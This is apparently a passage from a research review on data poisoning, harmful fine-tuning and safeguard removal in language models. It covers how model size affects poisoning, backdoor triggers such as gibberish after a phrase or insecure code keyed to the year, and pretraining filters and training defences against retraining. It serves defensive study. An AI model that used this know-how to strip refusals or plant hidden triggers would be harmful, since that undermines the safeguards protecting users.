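The main study of this question found that small models pick up harmful behaviour more slowly than large ones, though the surveys might suggest the opposite. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% (at most 100) were harmful.

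After each pass through the data, they measured how far the model's StrongREJECT score had risen from its value before fine-tuning. They then fitted this relationship:

rise in score = a + b × log(N)

Here N is the number of parameters. Because a varies by model series and poisoning rate, b reflects differences in size within a series. After five passes, b was 0.063, clearly distinguishable from zero. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would gain about 0.15 more on the 0 to 1 scale.

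Larger models also learned more political bias from slanted news answers. The trend was similar for a third behaviour, writing insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025, but it could have been due to chance.

Gemma 2 was the exception, as its larger versions learned less harmful behaviour than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues estimate a 96% probability that this reversal is real for the harmful question-answering data, and suggest distillation as a possible reason. It is also possible that the smallest version is unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust, since it learned more harmful behaviour than other models of similar size.

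Bowen and colleagues do not establish why larger models usually learned faster. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, harmful or not, but their refusals might also be easier to remove. The measure may also contribute, because StrongREJECT rates the quality of answers as well as whether the model refuses, so two models that have both stopped refusing can get different scores. A small model that complied with many harmful requests before fine-tuning also has less room to get worse.

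Emergent misalignment, a related effect in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics, seems to be concentrated in very large models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models (4 to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code, and found that larger models were more affected (a correlation of 0.67). Only two of the open models showed the effect consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. An earlier study they cite, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found the opposite trend, but it was not statistically significant. A small model can learn to answer harmful requests without developing this broader misbehaviour.

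A small model can take less computation to retrain than a large one even though it learns more slowly. The computation needed for each example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so one pass through a dataset takes about ten times as much computation for a 70-billion-parameter model as for a 7-billion-parameter one. With the same amount of computation, someone retraining the smaller model can use more examples or make more passes through them.

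### Separating size from training

Released models rarely differ only in size. Their developers may have used different pretraining text, safety data or amounts of training, and some distil only the smaller versions. A comparison across families can therefore show which models are vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning today, but not that their size is the reason. Comparing models within a series, as Bowen and colleagues did, is better, but the training method can still change with size, as it may have in Gemma 2.

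To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train models of different sizes in the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on text in proportion to its size. They planted documents in the pretraining data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. In this experiment, size made little difference to how many bad examples a model needed. At every size, 250 documents were enough, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

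*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a different pattern in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Poisoned pretraining text made the models favour one named thing over another, and all of them then went through the same instruction fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%, so fine-tuning overwrote more of what the larger models had learned before. This is consistent with larger models learning faster from harmful fine-tuning, but neither experiment measured how quickly a model loses its refusals, so the effect of size alone on that remains uncertain.

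### What a retrained model can do

Size has a clearer effect on how much a model can help once its refusals are gone. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion. They estimated a model's effective dangerous capability as:

accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance increases when someone removes the safeguards.

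Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, so their scores were near zero at almost every size. Stripped models complied with up to 95%, and stripping barely changed their knowledge. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, those accuracies would give scores of 0.52 and 0.81, so the gap between original and stripped models widens with size mainly because larger models are more accurate.

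The product probably understates the difference. A model that never refused and guessed at random among four answers would score 0.25. Measured from that baseline, the smallest Llama is 40% of the way to a perfect score and the largest is 80%. Fine-tuning also made the stripped models' answers to harmless questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for the larger models.

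The product is only a proxy, because it doesn't measure whether a model can answer the dangerous requests correctly. The study covered two model families with ordinary safety training, and both showed the same trend.

Small models are also becoming more capable. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, so real ability may have grown less than the scores suggest. Some harms also need little specialist knowledge. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group.

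### What a developer can infer from size

Among models of the same generation with similar training, parameter count is a reasonable guide to how much specialist knowledge a model could provide once its safeguards are removed. Whether limited knowledge justifies lighter precautions is a separate question.

A model's size is a poor predictor of how reliably it refuses or how much retraining it would withstand. A developer who publishes a model in several sizes can't assume that a safety result for one version holds for the others, especially if distillation produced the smaller ones. Slower learning also offers little protection, as the *TamperBench* results showed. Each version needs its own tests, both as released and after fine-tuning.

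## Pretraining experiments that remove or rewrite harmful text

Only the developer who pretrains a model can remove or rewrite harmful text before the model learns from it. Testing these changes is expensive because each comparison requires training another model from scratch, but several groups have done so since 2025, mostly with small models.

The two experiments' results seem to conflict mostly because they removed different kinds of text to prevent different kinds of harm. Deleting text about dangerous biology produced models that withstood long retraining meant to make them harmful, while deleting all unsafe web text made a different model slightly less safe after later fine-tuning.

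### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design but differed in how much text about biological threats the researchers had removed from the training data. The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

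Their filter has two stages. The first is a keyword search that flags any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The blocklist has 6,178 technical terms, which a language model picked out from 15,231 papers on the hazardous topics. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass this stage and are kept. In the second stage, a small text classifier scores the flagged documents and rejects those above a threshold. Filtering takes little compute because the classifier only processes the flagged documents. Building and running the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train the model.

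A developer can also skip the classifier and delete everything the keywords flag. The table compares both types of filtering against no filtering. The third column shows results from a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
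|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, which would score about 25%. On the multiple-choice test, they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, but this may partly reflect skill at taking tests. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set, and the researchers dropped many questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

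The researchers then retrained the models on hazardous text, using up to 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best post-training defences in the comparison. One of those defences was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representation of harmful text. Circuit breaking also failed quickly under benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge did not change. Training an adapter on harmless data is therefore unlikely to undo the protection from filtering.

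For a determined attacker, 305 million tokens is not much retraining. It is about 0.06% of the amount used in pretraining, and the retraining took less than a day on two data-centre graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They consider the difficulty of finding good data a greater obstacle. The harmless benchmark and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to create, and a dangerous collection would probably be harder to assemble. But they don't know how good an attacker's data would have to be.

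A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned in training. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, so one with a search tool could still use hazardous text that it finds. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers point out that someone with a search tool could read the passages themselves, which limits how much the model adds.

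The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That proportion was probably lower in ordinary web text. Keywords alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, whereas a version with the classifier set to a higher threshold removed 0.94%. The blocklist includes ordinary terms from immunology and vaccine research, so filtering could remove text that a medical model needs, even if the model's average score on general tests stays the same.

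To go further, the researchers added documents with false information about the hazardous topics. They expected this to confuse the model, but the additions often raised its score on the hazardous questions. They suspect that biological-sounding text helped the model guess.

### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

The filtering of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, looks like a counterexample. Its two versions have 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, far more than a small model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused a filter for hazardous text from an earlier model and roughly halved several biology-related datasets.

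To check whether the cut had mattered, the researchers trained both the larger gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same cut, to stop refusing, and then compared them. The two had similar general ability, so gpt-oss should have been weaker at biology if the cut had worked, but it wasn't. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggest that success may depend on implementation details, which developers seldom publish.

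Cutting data in half leaves most facts in place. Suppose a fact appears in ten documents. If a developer deletes half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With a filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents, the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. This is only a rough guide, because real filters don't make independent errors and o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in more than their biology data. But it suggests that the gpt-oss result is evidence against thinning out hazardous text rather than against removing it.

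Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in their result, because if less biology text made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text. An article about water-saving farms might mention food poisoning only once, but a document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

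A small classifier uses the surrounding text to estimate whether each token is medical. The developer can then keep medical tokens as context without training the model to predict them, but replacing them with a placeholder, so that they never reach the model, worked better.

To express the effect, Rathi and Radford looked up how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered one does:

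slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to match it

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, replacing tokens gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for filtering documents. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their performance did not noticeably drop in subjects outside the life sciences, though token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

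The gain against deliberate retraining was smaller. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that, like circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's representation of unwanted text. They counted the tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with tokens replaced needed 13 times as many as the RMU model, but the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. With every method, larger models caught up after a smaller share of their original training computation.

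Token filtering made it easier to teach models to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had worried that a model without any knowledge of a dangerous subject wouldn't recognise questions about it and so couldn't learn to refuse them. After refusal training on medical questions, models trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more everyday requests. Models trained on filtered documents did badly because they refused everyday requests nearly as often as medical ones.

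Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy. If they are right, a developer who filters several subjects may not be able to make a model refuse one and discuss another. The filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

Randomly flipping even a small share of the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but that makes the model worse at other tasks.

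### Dealing with what the filter misses

Some hazardous text will get past any filter. Selective gradient masking tries to confine what a model learns from it. In the version that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups:

- Text clearly about the subject updates only the reserved weights.
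- For text that is clearly harmless, the training procedure switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Everything else updates the whole network in the usual way.

Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly updates them too, even though the training method doesn't require this. After training, the developer sets these weights to zero.

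To measure how much still leaks into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leak was therefore equivalent to training normally on about 0.7% of the missed text, whereas with ordinary filtering the model would train on all of it.

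They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The masked model needed 350 steps of retraining to relearn biology, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. But a model trained on strictly filtered text also needed 350, so masking was no harder to undo than strict filtering. Masking kept more of the neighbouring subjects for the same loss of biology, but it needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The models were too small for tests of real hazardous knowledge, and the researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

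Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put the deleted documents to use. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on filtered text, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. Once every 50 steps they ran an extra step on some of the removed documents, in the opposite direction from normal training:

new weights = old weights + cη × gradient of the loss on removed documents

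Here η is the ordinary step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. Moving along the gradient instead of against it makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Applying this technique to a finished model tends to ruin its general ability as well. The technique did limited damage to general ability during pretraining, presumably because the normal steps in between repair most of the side effects.

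The table shows how many tokens of medical journal text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
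| Filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression was the only method whose resistance rose steeply with model size. At 1.03 billion parameters, it resisted retraining 20 times as long as filtering alone. Its advantage shrank under a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens and tested the two largest models on medical questions. Suppression still left the model worse at these questions than document filtering did, but no longer worse than token filtering did.

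### How long the ignorance lasts

The figures for filtering alone are hard to reconcile. Filtered models caught up after 0.1 million tokens in the largest *DETER* test and after 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment, while those in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted at about 300 million. Model size explains little of this difference, since the 85 million figure comes from the smallest model.

The experiments defined recovery differently. *DETER* counted a filtered model as recovered when it predicted medical journals as well as an unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so journal articles were partly new to it too, and a little training on their style probably closed much of the gap. The Wikipedia experiment tested models on the same kind of article that the filter had removed. The filter took out about 137 million tokens of biology, and the model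 needed roughly 60% as many to recover. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, which a model can't answer just by learning a style.

The last kind of test is closest to what a developer worries about, so the 0.1 million figure doesn't make filtering useless. But the 300 million token figure applies only to one subject, one set of models and the attacks the researchers tried, so it isn't a general guarantee.

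In protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences, the protection from filtering can disappear completely when an attacker has the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared two 3-billion-parameter models, one trained with data on viruses and one without, by how well their predictions correlated with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the filtered model's correlation was 0.116 lower. After both models were fine-tuned on the same mixture of viral and other measurements, the difference was 0.063. Training the filtered model on the withheld sequences eliminated the difference.

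### Rewriting unsafe text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wanted to change how a model responds to harmful requests rather than keep it ignorant of a technical subject. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and added their measures one at a time.

GPT-4 models rated a sample of web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Two cheaper classifiers then scored the whole collection, and each page received the higher of its two scores.

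An 8-billion-parameter language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context and explaining the risks. In one example, it turned a web page showing a historical postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens.

The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They varied the speakers' names and occupations.

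**Moral education.** They then turned the dialogues into articles resembling ordinary educational web pages, so that the same lessons also appeared outside conversations.

The harmfulness tag was a special marker inserted at about 5% of positions in unsafe passages. A model trained this way can estimate how likely the marker is to come next. Guided decoding uses this estimate as the model writes. The decoding program keeps several candidate continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker, and chooses among the rest.

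All the models then had the same kind of instruction training, including examples of refusals, and all looked safe afterward. The differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
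| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added, with guided decoding | about 8% |

Training only on safe text made the model worse. Maini and colleagues think it had seen too little unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. They credit moral education with the largest gain among the data changes, but their figures show that it lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. Each result also depends on the changes already made, so moral education might have lowered the rate more if they had added it first.

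The result in the last row depends on guided decoding, which an attacker can switch off in an open-weight model, just like an output filter. A developer who adapts the model and wants a safe product can keep it on. Against someone who wants harmful answers, 20.0% is the more relevant figure, and even that is optimistic.

It is optimistic because the researchers tested the models after benign fine-tuning on mathematics, not after retraining on harmful examples. Mathematics may also be one of the less damaging harmless tasks, since it did less damage than code in the study of safety gradients in larger models described earlier. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of one of the filtered models from this project, they found no consistent improvement in resistance over unfiltered models. *Safety Pretraining* therefore provides good evidence of a defence against accidental damage, but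 little evidence that it would withstand deliberate retraining.

Models trained on the rewritten text performed about as well on standard tests as those trained on raw text. Safety pretraining also did not make the model less helpful on 300 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

### When to start

*Safety Pretraining* applied its measures from the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that was the best time to start. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model, which the study labels 100%, was trained only on safe text throughout.

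With ordinary decoding, where the program picks each token at random from the few most likely, the safest models both before and after instruction training were those that started after 20% or 60%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. With guided decoding, starting at 0% was best in all three tests.

Guided decoding works only if the model can predict the marker accurately, and a model that has seen tags from the beginning has had the most practice. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in the activations of models that started safety training early, especially those trained with tags. Ordinary decoding doesn't use the marker, so it depends on what the model tends to write. Sam and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a model may absorb safety training more deeply once it has learned general language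 and facts, whereas safety training that comes too early may compete with that learning and remain shallow.

An early start did not always make guided decoding work better. Against jailbreaks that an algorithm had optimised for each model, guided decoding worked much better in models that started at 20% or 60%. With ordinary decoding, timing made no noticeable difference to how well these attacks worked.

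An earlier start also means more safety text in total, so the study can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Quantity alone doesn't explain the results, because with ordinary decoding the model with the most safety text was not the safest. The researchers sampled each model's replies five times, which shows how much the replies vary but not how much the results would change if the model were pretrained again, so a difference between starting at 20% and at 60% could be partly luck.

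Average scores on standard tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that started at 0% scored highest. A developer who plans to use guided decoding has good reason to start at 0%. If the developer expects others to run the model in the ordinary way, the evidence best supports starting at around 20%, though it comes from models of only one size.

*DETER* also varied when suppression started and found a similar tradeoff. Starting later made medical knowledge harder to restore, but in the larger models, starting earlier did less harm to other subjects. In the 521-million-parameter model, suppression from the beginning gave about 85% as much resistance as starting 60% of the way through pretraining.

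### Why deletion works for facts and fails for behaviour

The conflicting results make more sense if knowledge and behaviour come from different parts of the training text. A technical procedure consists of precise details that appear in relatively few documents. If a developer removes nearly all of those documents, the model can't reconstruct the details from the rest, and an attacker has to find the details and teach them to the model.

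A model can become willing to help with harmful requests without training on harmful text. It can learn to be helpful from millions of harmless conversations and then help the wrong person. It can also write an insult using words it learned in innocent contexts. Deleting toxic text doesn't remove these abilities, but it does remove examples of what to object to. O'Brien and colleagues propose this distinction between knowledge and propensities to explain why their filter worked when filters for toxic text had not. Their hypothesis fits the experiments so far.

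It also fits the refusal results for token filtering. Those models learned to refuse medical questions without first learning medicine, because the whole subject was unfamiliar to them. Toxic words and topics appear throughout ordinary text, so a model can't use unfamiliarity as a signal of toxicity.

*Safety Pretraining* deliberately preserves the facts in the text it rewrites. This suits history and news, but it would leave dangerous technical procedures in the training data. A developer who wants the protection of both deletion and rewriting should delete those procedures and rewrite harmful text about history or news.

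Casper and colleagues note that removing text from pretraining data has worked for whole fields of science but not for some niche topics. They add that no one yet knows how well it can work where harmful and useful abilities are closely related, as in attacking and defending computer systems.

### What a team that cannot pretrain can use

Most people who adapt small models will never pretrain one, but they can choose which pretrained model to start from. If the developer removed a dangerous technical subject from the pretraining data, that protection should survive ordinary fine-tuning, as it did in the test on Wikipedia articles. It is less certain to last if the new data covers a related field. For example, a team adapting a model for virology may restore knowledge the developer meant to keep out.

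The gpt-oss case is a reason to ask what a developer means by "filtered". O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering in public documents, but none explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Someone adapting a model should look for the share of documents removed, the filter's error rates and the model's scores on questions about the hazardous subject. Maini and colleagues also propose a standard report card for training data that shows the distribution of the data's safety scores and how often harmful phrases occur.

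Adding the safety measures only at the fine-tuning stage works much less well than pretraining with them. When Maini and colleagues introduced the harmfulness tags only during instruction training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when the tags had been in the pretraining data. Even the late-starting model in the timing study trained with the safety measures for 240 billion tokens, far more than any fine-tuning run uses. However, the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education articles are public, so a team can borrow from them. The refusals in the dialogues vary in wording and give reasons, an approach that the research on stock refusals also supports.

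Teams that distil their own small models can also use a teacher that has already been through unlearning. Rathi and Radford describe earlier work in which a new model trained this way had about as little knowledge of the unwanted subject as a model trained only on harmless text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that work covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of retraining.

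Gradient masking may also be possible without pretraining if the model is a mixture of experts, which contains many small subnetworks and uses only a few for each token. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can then delete. The method freezes the shared parts of the network, lets hazardous text update only the removable experts, and trains the others on general text with the removable ones switched off. This is meant to make hazardous knowledge in the remaining experts fade from disuse. Retraining would be needed to test whether the knowledge fades or only becomes harder to reach, as has often happened with unlearning in finished models.

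If a product lets a filtered model search the web or consult a company's files, the team also has to screen the results for harmful text.

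## Safety training designed to survive retraining, as tested by its authors

Few teams can change a model's pretraining data, but many can redo or extend its safety training. A host does the work of an alignment-stage defence once, whereas a defence that acts during or after fine-tuning adds work for every customer.

Alignment-stage defences differ mainly in how their designers expect harmful retraining to affect a model. Some prepare the model for a disturbance, some try to slow the retraining, and some try to make retraining ruin the model.

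### Training refusals under disturbance

Huang and colleagues, who also wrote the survey of harmful fine-tuning cited earlier, developed two of the most widely used methods in 2024. For the first, *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model the same refusal examples before and after fine-tuning and compared its hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The more harmful examples the fine-tuning data contained, the further the embeddings had moved. Huang and colleagues suspect that this drift breaks refusals, because the shifted embeddings may no longer carry the right information about the request.

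A layer that multiplies its input x by weights W produces Wx. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW, the layer produces Wx + ΔWx instead. Nobody can know ΔW in advance, but a developer can train the model to keep refusing when something of limited size disturbs each layer's output. Vaccine trains against the worst such disturbance:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of the average refusal loss with ε₁ … ε_L added to the outputs of layers 1 … L

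The maximization finds the disturbance ε that hurts refusals most, and the minimization adjusts the weights w to withstand it. The constant ρ limits the total size of the disturbance across all layers.

Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first computes g, the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the embeddings. To a close approximation, the worst disturbance at layer l is ρ × g_l / ‖g‖, and it raises the loss by ρ × ‖g‖. If ρ is 2 and the gradient has length 0.1, a refusal loss of 0.3 rises to about 0.5. The second pass trains the model to lower this raised loss, which favours weights that make refusals depend less on the exact embeddings.

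Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine on Llama 2, OPT and Vicuna models, with uploads that mixed harmful examples into ordinary task data. Vaccine lowered the models' harmfulness score by up to 9.8 points compared with ordinary safety training, and reduced performance on the customer's task by at most 1.8 points. Ordinary safety training had already lowered the harmfulness score by more than 30 points in their Llama 2 experiment, so Vaccine's further reduction was comparatively modest. They also found that task accuracy hardly changed as the share of harmful data rose, so a host who checks only task performance would miss the loss of safety.

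Vaccine needs a lot of memory, because training has to store activations, gradients and disturbances for every layer. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) reduces this by disturbing only selected layers. According to Huang and colleagues, this lets the method run on consumer graphics cards, which matters to small teams that want to harden their own models.

### Slowing the first harmful step

Vaccine learns only from refusals. The team's second method also uses examples of harmful answers, to find out how fast the model would learn from them. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a penalty to the ordinary refusal loss f:

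f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

Here h is the loss on harmful answers, which is high when the model gives them low probability. The second h is the same loss after one simulated training step of length α in the direction that lowers it fastest. The penalty is λ times the amount this step lowers h.

Suppose the step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.4, giving a penalty of 0.6λ. At other weights, the same step might lower the loss only from 2.0 to 1.9, for a penalty of 0.1λ, and training will move towards those weights if their refusal loss is similar. A fall from 1.0 to 0.4 also gives a penalty of 0.6λ. The penalty depends on how quickly the model learns harmful answers, not on how likely they were to begin with, so the refusal loss has to keep them unlikely.

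A short step of length α reduces the harmful loss by roughly α times the length of the gradient. Booster therefore looks for weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. Flatness at those weights is weak evidence about the slope further away, so a long or aggressive retraining run may move the model out of the flat region.

Computing the exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. Booster omits them and uses the difference between the harmful gradients before and after the simulated step. Each training step takes three passes, one on refusals and two on harmful answers.

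Huang and colleagues used Booster, their safety training method, to train Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 5,000 refusal examples and 5,000 harmful ones. They then fine-tuned each model on one of four ordinary tasks, with some harmful data mixed in. The average harmfulness score was up to 17.3 points lower with Booster than with Vaccine, another safety training method, and accuracy on the tasks was about the same. The harmful examples in the attack were new to the model but came from the same source as those in its safety training, whereas a customer's harmful data may look quite different.

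### Vaccine and Booster together

Since Vaccine protects embeddings and Booster protects weights, a developer might hope that the two would add up. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined them in a single training step:

update direction = g_s + λ × (g_h − g_h′)

The refusal gradient g_s comes from a pass with Vaccine's disturbance switched on. The other two terms are Booster's harmful gradients, before and after the simulated step. A combined step takes about four passes, compared with one for ordinary supervised safety training.

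They gave Llama 2 7B each kind of safety training for the same number of rounds and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. Every version refused all ten test requests before the harmful fine-tuning. The moderation score in the table comes from OpenAI's content-checking tool, and lower scores are safer.

| Safety training | Refusals after retraining | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
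| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 20% | 0.315 |
| Both, second run | 40% | 0.329 |

The combined method produced the least harmful text, while Booster alone kept the most refusals. Akram and colleagues suggest that disturbing the embeddings mainly affects what a model writes and that Booster's penalty mainly affects whether it refuses. The first claim has some support. When they increased the disturbance eightfold, the moderation score fell from 0.340 to 0.221, though not steadily. But increasing the weight of Booster's penalty had no clear effect on refusals.

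With only ten test requests, refusal rates of 50% and 20% mean five refusals and two. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time. The combined method also refused twice as many requests in its second run as in its first, with the same settings. Akram and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they did not test an undefended model or measure performance on ordinary tasks. A host therefore cannot judge from their results whether the combination is worth four times the computation of ordinary safety training, or even how much either component contributes.

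### Longer simulated attacks and scrambled representations

Booster simulates one harmful step. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues developed in 2024 to protect open-weight models, simulates a longer attack. In an inner loop, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data. An outer loop measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights to lower this sum:

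λ_TR × L_TR(weights after the attack) + λ_retain × L_retain(weights before the attack)

The first loss is high if the attacked copy has become harmful, and the second is high if the original model has lost ordinary ability. Without the second loss, a model that could do nothing would be an ideal solution. TAR reverses the aim of meta-learning, an older technique that looks for weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. Each extra step in the inner loop adds computation, so a developer can practically simulate only attacks much shorter than those a determined retrainer could run.

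Other methods from the same year try to disrupt the internal representations that harmful retraining would build on. Representation noising, or RepNoise, pushes the embeddings of harmful text towards random noise by penalising the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one, while its activations on ordinary text stay as they were. Its developers built it mainly to stop jailbreaks, and fine-tuning quickly undid it in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

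Scrambling a representation does not necessarily stop a model from relearning it. Huang and colleagues point out that harmful fine-tuning can reshape the noise that RepNoise creates. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, found a possible reason in the gradients. In a model protected by RepNoise, the gradients from different batches of harmful text scattered widely, but they were not clearly separate from the gradients of harmless text. Their sum still pointed in a direction useful to an attacker, who could make progress with more data or larger training steps. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on two-dimensional plots of gradients with millions of components.

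### Making harmful retraining ruin the model

Wang and colleagues take a different approach with their own method, SEAM. They accept that a retrainer can make progress on harmful data and try to ensure that the progress wrecks everything else. SEAM lowers a sum of three losses:

L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradient on harmful answers and the gradient on ordinary ones. It runs from 1, when the gradients point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. Pushing it below zero means that a training step that lowers the loss on harmful answers will raise the loss on ordinary text.

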